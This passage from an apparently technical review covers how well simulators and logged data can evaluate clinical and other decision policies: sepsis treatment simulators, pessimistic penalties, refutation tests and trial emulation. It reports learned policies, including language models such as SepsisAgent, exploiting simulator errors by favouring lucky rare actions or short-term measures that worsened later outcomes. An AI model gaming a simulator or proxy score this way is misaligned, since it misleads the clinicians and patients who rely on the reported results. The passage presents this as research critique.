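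Over 100 steps, $T\varepsilon$ reaches 100 points, which rules nothing out, while the tighter formula gives 63. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that the standard bounds on value error are loose because they similarly overestimate how errors in the probabilities compound. The error in a policy's value can still grow faster than $T\varepsilon$ when rewards arrive at every step, because an early mistake affects all the later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound that grows with the square of the effective number of steps, and notes that some researchers therefore simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

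An error of 1% per step would be very good for a simulator fitted to hospital records. If 10% of patients in some state deteriorate after a treatment, an estimate from 20 cases has a typical error of 6.7 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes 900 cases. But the formula describes the worst case, in which every error pushes the result in the same direction. Random errors in different states partly cancel when the evaluator chose the policy independently of those errors.

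The simulator's error must also be small for the states and actions that occur under the new policy, but developers usually measure it on treatments the doctors chose. The survey's second bound accounts for this by adding a term for how far the new policy differs from the one that produced the data.

Li and colleagues' simulator shows how uneven the errors can be even under ordinary care. It predicted well from fixed patient histories, and about 94% of the time it ranked a patient who died in hospital as more likely to die than one who survived. They then simulated 14 days of intensive care for 670 held-out patients. The average stay was close to the real one (2.92 days against 2.80), but 44.2% of simulated patients started breathing support, compared with 29.7% of real ones. Only 5.3% of simulated patients died in intensive care, compared with 7.6% of real ones. This simulator would be adequate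 for estimating bed occupancy but a poor basis for a claim about deaths.

### Why the best policy in the simulator looks too good

A learning algorithm that picks the actions with the highest predicted reward favours lucky actions, just as picking the best of many noisy policy scores favours lucky policies. Suppose a state has ten possible treatments, each with a true survival rate of 80%, and the log contains 20 cases of each. By chance, the highest recorded survival rate among the ten will average about 93%. With only five cases of each, there is a 98% chance that at least one treatment will have a perfect record.

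The same selection happens in every state. The algorithm also learns to steer patients towards states from which the simulator predicts overly good outcomes, so the errors no longer cancel. A simulator can therefore be fairly accurate for the doctors' policy but greatly overestimate how well a policy trained in it would perform.

Choudhary and colleagues' benchmark gives a clear example. When they lowered the number of cases needed to trust an action's estimated effect from 20 to five, the threshold used for the AI Clinician, predicted survival changed as follows:

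| Policy | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 78% | 74% |
| Clinicians | 78% | 77% |
| Best policy in the simulator | 88% | 96% |

The survival rate in the data was 77%. Lowering the threshold barely changed the clinicians' result, but it cut the simulated death rate under the best policy from 12% to 4% and raised the average simulated stay to 24.8 steps, compared with 13.3 in the data. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the policy was exploiting rare actions that happened to have good outcomes. To test this, they repeatedly removed random sets of actions from both versions. Results varied more with the lower threshold, as one would expect if the policy depended on a few such actions.

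The higher threshold reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Choudhary and colleagues treat the simulator as the truth and did not test policies in a second simulator built from other patients' data, so nobody knows how much of the 88% is real. They intend the benchmark for comparing how well and how quickly algorithms learn, and suggest that others could make it more medically accurate. They warn that its policies, if used to treat patients, may change vasopressor doses abruptly, which can be dangerous, and may do badly if standards of care change.

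Gottesman and colleagues' model went past what was possible. With survival worth 100, death worth −100, a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a death rate of $m$ gives a policy value of roughly

$$V\approx 0.95^{13}\,(100-200m)$$

The value is about 30 at the actual death rate of 21% and would be about 50 with no deaths. The model predicted about 70 for the learned policy. To reach 70, the policy would have to prevent every death and also cut the average stay roughly in half, because earlier rewards are discounted less.

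### Policies trained in neural simulators

Kiani and colleagues had similar trouble when they rewarded a policy only for the final outcome. The policy chose nearly the same treatment every time, and its simulated patients had very short stays. They suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a small set of treatments that happened to have good outcomes in the data. Penalising large doses made the policy less extreme but no more varied. Adding rewards for improvements in organ function and blood lactate produced a more realistic mix of treatments, but stays were still far too short.

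They thought the network that predicts the end of a stay was probably overfitted too, although it was 97% accurate. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because, if stays last 13 steps on average, a model that always predicts that the patient will remain is right 92% of the time. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by simulating a fixed number of steps and scoring the patient's predicted condition. A policy therefore can't exploit early discharges in this simulator, but the simulator also doesn't predict when patients leave or die.

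Raghu and colleagues were more cautious. Their simulator became less accurate over longer simulations, so they trained policies on runs of only ten steps, starting from a policy that imitated the doctors and changing it slowly. The simulator was also less accurate for the least and most severely ill patients, so they tried leaving those patients' treatment to the doctors.

They scored the results by weighting and by a doubly robust method, not by running the policies in the simulator. The clinicians scored 10.2 and 9.87, respectively. Using the learned policy only for moderately ill patients raised the scores to 12.1 and 12.8, while using it only for the mildest and most severe cases lowered both to about 7.6. These estimates have the usual weaknesses, but they fit the idea that a learned policy does worst where its simulator is least accurate. A third method, a regression, scored every combination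 between 9.33 and 9.36, so it could not distinguish the policies.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Developers can discourage a policy from exploiting these errors by penalising actions whose effects the simulator can't predict reliably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ measures the simulator's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers usually estimate $u$ by training several networks on the same log and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Other methods change the simulator so that a policy that leaves well-known states gets a bad outcome. Both approaches are called *pessimistic*.

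*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the penalised score is a lower bound on the policy's real value if $u$ is always at least as large as the simulator's true error. This follows from the argument about accumulating errors. Suppose the score is the probability of survival, $\lambda$ is 1, and treatment lasts 13 steps. One policy has a simulated survival rate of 90% with an uncertainty of 2% per step, so it scores 64%. Another has a simulated rate of 82% with an uncertainty of 0.2% per step, so it scores 79.4%. The algorithm will choose the second policy, whose true survival rate is at least 79.4%.

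*MOPO* (2020), which introduced a widely used method of this kind, proves a related guarantee that the learned policy will do about as well as any policy that stays where the simulator's uncertainty is small. In the survival example, the learned policy can fall short of another policy by at most twice the other policy's expected total penalty. If the simulator is accurate for the doctors' usual treatments, the learned policy should do little worse than the doctors on average.

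But nobody can calculate the true error from the log. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO uses disagreement between networks as a practical substitute. The proof does not cover the case where networks with the same structure make the same mistake, so that they agree and the penalty is too small.

Hidden confounding causes this kind of shared mistake. Disagreement between networks measures uncertainty due to limited data, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that this uncertainty shrinks as coverage grows. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, networks trained on a million patients would all make the same wrong prediction, so the penalty would be almost zero. The penalty could even make the problem worse by pushing the policy towards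 common treatments, which have plenty of data but may be just as confounded. Oberst and Sontag's learned policy took only actions that appear in the log, and the simulator still greatly overestimated its value.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, describe a likely case in real records. They trained an ensemble of networks to recommend sepsis treatments and estimate their uncertainty. For patients close to death, the networks consistently recommended vasopressors, whereas doctors gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The difference persisted when the researchers required more of the networks to agree. They caution that this doesn't show the doctors were wrong. Families often decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures.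 The training data didn't include those decisions, so requiring more agreement between the networks could not reveal them.

### Patient world models in 2026

Researchers now often call this kind of learned simulator a *patient world model*. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan et al., 2026) uses one to train SepsisAgent, a small language model that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. SepsisAgent proposes several treatments, gets the simulator's prediction for each, and then chooses one. Because the simulator returns only the average predicted response, a dose that usually helps slightly but occasionally causes a collapse could look like a mild improvement.

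Wu and colleagues first gave the simulator to existing language models without further training, with mixed results. Gemini-3-Flash's doubly robust score fell from 8.17 to 4.05, while o3's rose from 8.32 to 8.78. Wu and colleagues explain that the models sometimes chose treatments that improved the simulated patient's short-term measurements but worsened later outcomes. They then trained SepsisAgent by reinforcement learning in the simulator, with penalties for breaking sepsis guidelines.

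On 725 recorded stays, SepsisAgent had a doubly robust score of 10.01, compared with 5.06 for the clinicians. But the untrained version of the same language model scored 7.79, even though it followed the guidelines only 78% of the time, compared with almost 95% for the clinicians. Nearly every other policy in the comparison also beat the clinicians. This is more likely because the score is too high for policies that depart from the clinicians' decisions than because almost all of these policies would save more patients.

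The safety results are easier to interpret. SepsisAgent recommended an extreme underdose or overdose in 0.22% of cases, compared with 0.54% for the clinicians. Wu and colleagues did not use the rules that define these extremes in training. As with any replay, this is good evidence of what SepsisAgent would choose, but not of what would happen to patients next. Wu and colleagues checked the simulator by measuring its prediction errors on recorded treatments, and they say the system is not intended for real clinical decisions.

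Li and colleagues use their simulator for more limited questions, such as how many beds a unit needs and whether staff should deal with urgent tasks first. They state that it learns associations under past care, not causal effects, and they don't use it to estimate whether delays cause deaths. They ran the same staffing rules on real and simulated patient histories. With few staff, putting urgent tasks first reduced their total waiting time by 15.0 hours per patient with the real histories and 15.8 with the simulated ones. This close match supports using the simulator to compare staffing rules, as long as the rules don't change how patients' illnesses develop.

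Most work on medical world models has not reached testing on patients. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of such a model. They describe most current work as retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical. The insulin policy that Wang and colleagues trained in a patient model and then tried on 16 patients seems to be a rare exception.

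## Can the log show that the simulator is right?

Jeter and colleagues also complained that the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski and colleagues, had not shown how well its simulator fitted the data. The developers replied with a check they had left out of the original article for lack of space. They simulated 2.5 million patients, in 1,000 batches of 2,500, starting each patient in a randomly sampled state and applying the clinicians' policy until death or discharge. Average mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. The developers called these results "very accurate".

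The match is close, but a simulator fitted by counting passes this check almost automatically, even if it is badly wrong about what treatments do.

### Why the averages match

Let $n_0(s)$ be the number of recorded patients who started in state $s$, $n(s)$ the number of recorded visits to $s$, and $n(s,s')$ the number of recorded moves from $s$ to $s'$. Every visit is either a start or an arrival, so

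$$n(s')=n_0(s')+\sum_s n(s,s')$$

Under the clinicians' policy, the fitted simulator moves a patient from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $\hat P(s'\mid s)=n(s,s')/n(s)$. Substituting this gives

$$n(s')=n_0(s')+\sum_s n(s)\,\hat P(s'\mid s)$$

If as many simulated patients as real ones start in each state, the expected visits in the simulator satisfy the same equation as the visits in the log. That equation has only one solution as long as every simulated stay eventually ends, so simulated patients visit every state, including death, exactly as often on average as real ones did. The average length of stay therefore matches too. These averages would match even if the developers had sorted patients into states at random.

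The AI Clinician's averages are slightly off, as expected, because its developers removed rare transitions and ran a limited number of simulations. The standard deviation of mortality between batches was 0.86 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 0.8 in batches of 2,500, so the 0.86 figure doesn't measure the simulator's error.

The check can catch a programming mistake or a careless removal of data. It does not test the simulator's prediction for the learned policy. That policy chooses different actions, so the prediction depends on the estimated effect of each action separately. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, the simulator reproduced the clinicians' mortality exactly, but its predicted mortality for never treating was wrong by 20 percentage points.

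A simulator can also fit the log poorly even when their averages match. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the simulator from the developers' published code and compared its distribution of stay lengths under the clinicians' policy with the recorded one. The recorded lengths were roughly bell-shaped, with many stays cut off at the 20-step limit. The simulator produced too many short stays, and the number of stays fell steadily as length increased.

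### Refuting a simulator without certifying it

Even an unlimited log leaves the effects of untried actions unknown, so nobody can use it to certify a simulator without a further assumption. Cornish and colleagues describe two situations where such an assumption is reasonable. The first is when the logged actions were randomised. The second is in low-level physics or engineering, where the recorded measurements and the action may completely determine what happens next. In ordinary hospital records, the actions aren't randomised and the recorded measurements don't capture everything that affects the outcome.

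They therefore propose trying to prove the simulator wrong. The evaluator derives a statement that must be true if the simulator is interventionally correct, then searches the log for evidence that the statement is false. A refuted statement shows that the simulator has a fault and roughly where it is. If no statement is refuted, the simulator may still be wrong.

Manski's worst-case bounds provide such statements for a single decision. Over several decisions, an evaluator often wants to test a group defined by how patients respond, such as those whose blood pressure stays normal without a vasopressor. But if a doctor gave the drug in the first hour, nobody knows what that patient's blood pressure would have been without it, so nobody knows whether the patient belongs in the group.

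Cornish and colleagues solve this by following each patient only until the real treatment differs from the one being tested. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with normal blood pressure. The evaluator wants to know how many of those whose pressure is still normal after one hour would have low pressure after two hours without vasopressors.

- In the first hour, 100 patients get a vasopressor. They stay in the calculation, because nothing observed before that point excludes them.
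- Of the other 900, 100 have abnormal pressure after an hour and drop out.
- Of the remaining 800, 40 get a vasopressor in the second hour and 760 do not. Among those 760, 38 end with low pressure.

The calculation now includes 900 patients, of whom 140 departed from the tested treatment. If none of the 140 would have had low pressure under that treatment, the rate is 38/900, or 4.2%. If all of them would have, it is 178/900, or 19.8%. The true rate must lie between these figures, even if the doctors used information that the log does not contain.

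In general, the width of the bounds, as a share of the outcome's possible range, is

$$1-P\big(A_{1:t}=a_{1:t}\mid X_{0:N}\in B_{0:N}\big)$$

Here $a_{1:t}$ is the tested treatment, $A_{1:t}$ the one actually given, $N$ the last step at which they still agree, and $B$ the group's definition at each step. In the example, the width is $1-760/900$, or 15.6%. The bounds are narrow when doctors usually gave the tested treatment to patients like these. Groups must also cover a range of values, such as blood pressure from 65 to 80 mmHg, because conditioning on exact values of a continuous measurement can leave bounds that rule out nothing, as Cornish and colleagues prove.

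To turn the bounds into a test, the evaluator gives simulated patients the same treatment and selects the same group. If 30% of them have low pressure after two hours, the simulator appears to be wrong, because 30% is above the upper bound. The evaluator must still allow for chance, which Cornish and colleagues do with Hoeffding's inequality. This gives a margin of error that is valid for any distribution of a bounded outcome:

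$$\text{margin}=(y_{\text{up}}-y_{\text{lo}})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 900 real patients, 900 simulated ones and a 5% chance of a false alarm ($\alpha=0.05$), each margin is 4.5 percentage points. The margins raise the upper bound to 24.3% and lower the simulated rate to 25.5%, so the test still rejects the simulator. But if this were one of 1,442 tests, the strictest correction for multiple testing would widen each margin to 7.8 points, and the test would no longer reject it. The method therefore keeps false alarms very rare but misses many real errors.

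### The Pulse Physiology Engine

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source program that simulates the human body. Pulse is a mechanistic simulator, built from knowledge of physiology rather than fitted to the hospital log. Its developers had compared its outputs with values from the medical literature and with expert opinion.

The real data were 11,677 sepsis trajectories from MIMIC-III, covering the first four hours of intensive care in one-hour steps. Cornish and colleagues used 583 of them to choose what to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. They looked at 14 physiological quantities under combinations of treatment and patient group that occurred at least once in the smaller set. This gave 721 combinations and, with an upper and a lower bound for each, 1,442 hypotheses. Blood sodium and similar measurements have no obvious best or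 worst value, so they limited each one to the range between its 20th and 80th percentiles. They then started Pulse with real patients' initial measurements, gave it the chosen treatments, and generated 26,115 simulated trajectories.

The test rejected hypotheses about ten quantities, including 24 of 94 hypotheses about blood chloride, 21 of 94 about sodium and 10 of 86 about skin temperature. Each quantity's errors were consistently in one direction. For example, Pulse's values for chloride and skin temperature were too low, and its values for sodium and glucose were too high. A developer can use such findings to repair the program, and a user can avoid relying on those outputs.

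Cornish and colleagues rejected many more hypotheses when they used bounds that account for how patients responded along the way. They rejected 13 hypotheses about potassium with these newer bounds, but none with Manski's original bounds, which ignore those responses. With the original bounds, they also rejected only one hypothesis about chloride.

They also compared Pulse directly with the recorded outcomes of patients who got the same treatment, but in some cases this comparison was misleading. For blood bicarbonate, the test refuted Pulse's prediction for one patient group after one hour and found no error in another group at any of the four hours, even though the simulated and recorded averages were closer in the first group. For glucose, two pairs of histograms looked almost identical, but the test rejected Pulse in only one case.

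The recorded average always lies between the two bounds. If most doctors gave the tested treatment, the bounds are close together, so even a small gap between the simulator and the data can show that the simulator is wrong. If many doctors gave something else, the bounds are further apart, and a large gap may only mean that the patients who got the treatment were unusual.

### Why the log rarely refutes a simulator fitted to it

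The same fact limits the test for simulators fitted to logged data. If a simulator exactly reproduces the average outcome of the patients who got a treatment, its prediction will always be inside the bounds, however strong the hidden confounding. The simulator from the example with unrecorded severity therefore passes, although its prediction for never treating is far too low. Pulse could fail more easily because it had not been fitted to these patients.

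The test can still expose other faults in a simulator fitted to data, such as poor state groupings or a neural network that fits some patients badly, especially if the evaluator uses records held back from the fitting. But it is weakest for long sequences of treatment and for treatments that doctors rarely gave, which are often where a learned policy differs from current practice.

Pulse could have passed all 1,442 tests and still been incorrect, and its few failures do not show that it is useless for every purpose. The tests covered measurements such as sodium and temperature but not survival, and a pass would count as evidence only while patients and their care stayed the same.

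### What clinicians saw in the simulated stays

Experts can also review the simulator's output. Ji and colleagues did this with their rebuilt AI Clinician, using 20,090 intensive care admissions. They looked for states in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, and for patients whose predicted outcome was far better than the real one. They then simulated five futures for each selected patient and compared them with the clinical notes.

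One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave about 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose. Her scans had already shown signs of fluid in the lungs, so the recommended treatment would probably have put her at greater risk. In two of the five simulated futures, she left intensive care within four hours of getting the vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch for problems before discharging them from intensive care.

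The algorithm recommended the treatment because all six patients in that state who had received it survived. Among those who got the usual treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. The algorithm compared a 100% survival rate with one of 92% without accounting for how few patients the first rate was based on.

The other patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. Doctors, the patient and the family eventually agreed to stop aggressive treatment, and he died. He was alive after 90 days in all five simulated futures, with only restrained use of fluids and vasopressors. Ji and colleagues did not find this credible, since neither treatment would remove the tumour.

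The researchers then checked the whole dataset, because two patients chosen for looking odd can't show how common such errors are. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of simulated ones ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of real ones. The researchers also examined the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the action the policy recommended. The usual treatment in 99 of these states included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87.

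They traced the early discharges partly to how the data were prepared. Records stopped after 20 steps, and the code moved each remaining patient straight to "survived" or "died", depending on what had happened by day 90, even though many were still in intensive care. The simulator doesn't track how long a patient has stayed, so it learned that a patient in a similar condition might leave at any time, even at the start of a stay. The finding is useful because the developers can fix the problem. Comparing average mortality and length of stay would not have revealed it.

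But inspection only finds errors that look wrong to a clinician. In the severity example, a simulated patient who survives without treatment looks ordinary, and the error is in how often this happens. Clinicians may also reject a correct prediction because it conflicts with what they were taught, which is a problem when the policy is meant to improve on their habits.

### Predicting a randomised trial

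None of these checks directly measures what happens when somebody changes the treatment. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) adds a term for this gap. If a simulator's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for the treatment patients received, its error for another treatment is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$, where $\delta$ is an extra penalty for extrapolating. The penalty is probably small for two similar doses of one drug and larger for a treatment unlike anything in the data. It cannot be calculated from the recorded outcomes of the treatment patients received.

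A randomised trial can partly test whether the simulator is right. In the severity example, the simulator matches the recorded deaths in both groups perfectly and so predicts that treatment raises mortality, but a trial would show that treatment lowers it. Laudy treats this pattern, a good fit to each treatment but the wrong difference between them, as a sign that accuracy on the log has not carried over to the effect of treatment.

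Trials have rarely tested simulators of this kind, but many researchers have checked whether simpler analyses of medical records agree with trials. The best-known project is RCT-DUPLICATE. Its rationale, quoted in a Duke University presentation (2022), is that if such analyses consistently match published trials and predict the results of ongoing ones, people can have more confidence in them where no trial exists.

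*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's results for 32 drug trials. The team used American insurance claims to copy each trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as possible, adjusted for more than 100 patient characteristics, and registered each plan before analysing the results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed 106 pairs of a trial and its emulation, drawn from 49 studies.

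| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation of effects | Difference within chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, all trials | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Insurance claims, closely copied trials | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Insurance claims, other trials | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all trials | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2026 review, closely copied trials | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

Records can therefore give good answers, especially when researchers can copy the trial's design. But all 32 trials had looked feasible to copy, and Wang and Schneeweiss defined "closely copied" after seeing the results. Some disagreements were serious. In IMPACT, a trial of drugs for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85 (a 15% lower event rate with the new treatment), but in the claims analysis it was 1.13 (a 13% higher rate). Both results were statistically significant. They may differ partly because patients in the trial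 had to stop their existing maintenance drugs, which rarely happens in ordinary care.

Agreement "within chance" is also easier to reach when the estimates are imprecise. The project's strongest evidence is that its predictions for two trials, made before the results were public, both agreed with the results. For PRONOUNCE, which compared prostate cancer drugs, the predicted hazard ratio was 1.35 and the result was 1.28. But the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so any equally precise prediction from about 0.54 to 3.0 would have counted as agreement. CAROLINA, a trial of diabetes drugs, was a harder test. The prediction was 0.91 and the result was 0.98, and only predictions between about 0.80 and 1.21 would have agreed.

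Researchers who know a trial's result can adjust their analysis towards it, even unintentionally, so it matters whether the prediction comes first. The 2026 review states that all its analyses followed the publication of the trial. It also cites an earlier survey by Hemkens and colleagues of routine-record studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies overestimated the benefits of treatment, and the ratio between their mortality estimates and those of the trials was 1.31. They were less carefully designed than the recent studies, so timing may not be the only reason for the overestimate.

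Less selective comparisons have found weaker agreement. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared randomised and non-randomised evidence on 346 questions about drugs. It found no strong tendency for non-randomised studies to err in one direction, but the two estimates differed by a factor of at least two in 35.0% of cases and led to different statistical conclusions in 37.6%. *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that only 9 of 21 emulations agreed with their trials on both the size of the effect and its statistical significance.

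The evidence closest to sepsis care is limited. Only two of the 106 pairs in the 2026 review concerned intensive care. *Can We Trust Observational Studies Using Propensity Scores* (Kitsios, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2015) made 18 comparisons between trials and observational studies of critical care. Only one difference was statistically significant, but in a third of the comparisons the estimates differed by more than 30%. Vasopressors are particularly hard to study with observational data because doctors keep adjusting the dose until it has the desired effect, so the sickest patients end up with the most. *Observational research for therapies titrated to effect* simulated this situation and found that standard adjustments for severity gave biased estimates. Larger samples made those estimates more precise but did not remove the bias.

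Most of these analyses estimated the effect of choosing one treatment over another. A sepsis simulator has to predict the effects of a long series of doses, and its errors can accumulate, so it could well agree with trials less closely than these analyses did.

To test such a simulator, developers could write each arm of a trial as a policy, start the simulator with similar patients, and publish the predicted difference in outcomes before the trial's results are published. The results of the early vasopressor trial by Peake and colleagues are already out, so they can't test a true prediction, but they could still expose a large error. A simulator would clearly fail if it predicted that a general shift to vasopressors would prevent nearly all deaths. Predictions of a 10% reduction or no effect would both pass, because the trial's interval includes both. Developers could still predict the result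 of the pending trial of two thresholds for starting vasopressin. A correct prediction would support the simulator's estimates for those two strategies, but a learned policy that doses each patient differently would still need its own evidence.

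## When does replaying a log give the right answer?

Replay goes wrong for sepsis patients because their next blood pressure reading depends on the dose they have just received. In some other settings, researchers have tested policies on old records, then confirmed the results by running the policies for real. They did this with news stories on a website, stock in a retailer's warehouses and balloons in the stratosphere. Driving logs are harder to use because other drivers react to the tested car.

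### News stories shown at random

In 2009 the Yahoo! front page highlighted one news story for each visitor, from a pool of about 20 that editors refreshed every hour. The company wanted to know which rule for choosing the story would get the most clicks. Its log recorded whether visitors clicked on the story they saw, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used a ten-day log of about 40 million events from visitors who were shown stories at random. The evaluator goes through these visits one at a time and checks which story the new policy would choose. If the visitor saw that story, the evaluator keeps the visit and records whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise it discards the visit. The policy's estimated value is the click rate among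 the visits it kept.

Suppose there are $K$ stories. Let $x$ be what the log says about a visitor, $r$ the list of stories the visitor would click on if shown them, and $A$ the story the site picked at random. Since the random pick doesn't depend on $x$ or $r$,

$$P(\text{keep},x,r)=P(x,r)\,P\big(A=\pi(x)\mid x,r\big)=\frac{P(x,r)}{K}$$

Every visit has the same chance of being kept, $1/K$, so the kept visits are a random sample of all visits. In each, the visitor saw what the policy would have shown. Choosing what to show at random rules out hidden confounding, even if the log leaves out something that affects clicks. It also gives every kept visit the same importance weight, so a few visits can't dominate the result.

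The method also works for a policy that learns as it goes, as long as it learns only from the kept visits. Li and colleagues prove that the policy's history then has the same distribution as it would on the live site. Their earlier paper, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), also describes the method and argues that fitting a simulator to the log would introduce its own bias.

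The drawback is that the evaluator discards most of the log. With 20 stories, about 2 million of 40 million visits remain, which is still plenty for estimating a click rate. If the true rate were 5%, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.03 percentage points.

Few records of long treatments would match a given policy throughout, even if doctors chose at random. With just two treatments to choose from at each of 13 steps, only one patient in 8,192 would match. News recommendation avoids this problem because one visitor's click has little effect on the next visitor.

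Even there, decisions about the same person are not fully independent. Someone who keeps seeing the same story becomes less likely to click on it, and this happens more under a policy that keeps showing the most popular story than under one that picks stories at random. Li and colleagues therefore counted consecutive views of a story by the same person as one visit.

### How the replayed click rates compared with live ones

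During the same ten days, Yahoo! served another group of visitors with a policy that estimated each story's popularity every five minutes and showed the one with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues replayed this policy's choices on the random log. The replayed and live click rates were very close each day, and for individual stories with more than 20,000 live views. The error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of kept visits, as the theory predicts.

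They also tested three learning algorithms live. The first showed the most popular story overall, the second showed the most popular story among people of similar age and gender, and the third chose a story for each user. This comparison was less controlled because the site had business rules that the log did not record, such as forcing a story to appear at certain times. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the ratio of replayed to live clicks for each algorithm on each day. If the business rules affected all the algorithms equally, the three ratios on a given day should be the same.

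Over 16 days, the ratios for the first two algorithms lay close to a line with a slope of 1.019. For the individual and overall algorithms, the slope over 18 days was 1.113. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares algorithms reliably. The second slope is a reason for some caution, though, because a difference of a few percent between those two algorithms in replay might not appear on the live site.

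A dull story does little harm, so Yahoo! could show stories at random. Li and colleagues acknowledge that uniform random choice may be too strict a requirement for riskier applications. The method also works with unequal probabilities if the evaluator knows them, but then it discards even more data.

### Past demand as a simulator

Replay can cope with many decisions in a row if the recorded events would have happened whatever the policy did. Such events are *exogenous inputs*. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) studies problems of this kind, in which the next state depends on the current state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and an exogenous input $\xi_t$:

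$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,\xi_t)$$

In a warehouse, the state is the stock, the action is the order and the exogenous input is customer demand. If orders arrive immediately and customers don't wait for missing items, $f$ is simple arithmetic. Next week's stock is this week's stock plus the order minus demand, or zero if demand exceeds the stock and order combined.

Suppose a shop started with 5 units and customers wanted 8, 3 and 6 units over the next three weeks. The manager ordered 10 units each week, sold all 17, and had 18 left over. Ordering 4 units each week would have given the shop 9, 5 and 6 units to sell from, so it would also have sold 17, with none left over. The evaluator can work this out even if nobody has ever ordered 4 units.

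The log therefore doesn't need to cover the new policy's actions, and hidden confounding of the orders doesn't matter. The manager may have ordered more because of a festival that nobody recorded, but the evaluator needs only the demand from the log, not an estimate of the orders' effects.

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon used this approach to train and test ordering policies in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022). They treated demand, purchase costs, selling prices and suppliers' delivery times as exogenous. Retailers normally set their own selling prices, but Madeka and colleagues argue that matching competitors' prices leaves them little control. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) likewise counts price as exogenous only if the policy doesn't set it.

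They also prove a guarantee for records that contain every exogenous input. If the log covers $N$ independent products over $T$ weeks, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated value of every policy in a set of $M$ policies is within

$$T\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its true value, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible weekly rewards. With 80,000 products, a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, the error is at most about 1% of the largest possible range of total reward. Picking the best-scoring policy is therefore much less risky than it was with 37 matching patients. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) calls this an exponential improvement over the general problem, where the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. But products are never fully independent.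 A recession or a holiday affects thousands of them at once, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Demand that the log missed

A log of sales omits any demand that exceeded the stock. If a warehouse has 5 units and 8 customers each want one, the log records 5 sales. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction in its inventory problem, where the manager observes sales but not demand. How much demand goes unrecorded depends on the old policy, since more is lost from the log when the manager orders too little.

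Madeka and colleagues estimated the missing demand from visits to the product's web page, which continue when the product is out of stock. Suppose 100 people viewed the page while the product was in stock and 5 bought it. If another 60 viewed the page after the product sold out, the corrected demand is $5+0.05\times 60=8$, assuming they would have bought at the same rate. Madeka and colleagues show that errors in such estimates add to the error in a policy's estimated value, in proportion to the length of the test.

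### The inventory trial

The data covered 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019. Madeka and colleagues trained their policies on the first 104 weeks and tested them on the last 19. They compared the policies with an "oracle" policy that was given all future demand, prices and delivery times. Starting from the stock that a classical ordering rule would have left, the best learned policy earned 79% of the oracle's reward. The classical rule earned 65%, and an adjusted version earned 74%.

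They then ran a 26-week trial with 10,000 products, randomly assigning some to the learned policy and the rest to the classical rule, which was the production system at the time. The learned policy cut inventory by 12%, give or take 6 points, with no statistically significant change in revenue. This was consistent with the replay, where the learned policy had also ordered less. The trial did not test the predicted gain in reward or whether the learned policy would beat the adjusted rule.

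Few simulators have had a randomised test like this one, but Madeka and colleagues still warn that systematic differences between their simulator and reality could make its comparisons meaningless. The simulator assumes that suppliers always deliver the full order. If they often deliver less, a policy that always buys more might do better in reality because it has spare stock. The log also has no delivery time for weeks without an order, so the simulator draws delivery times from a forecast.

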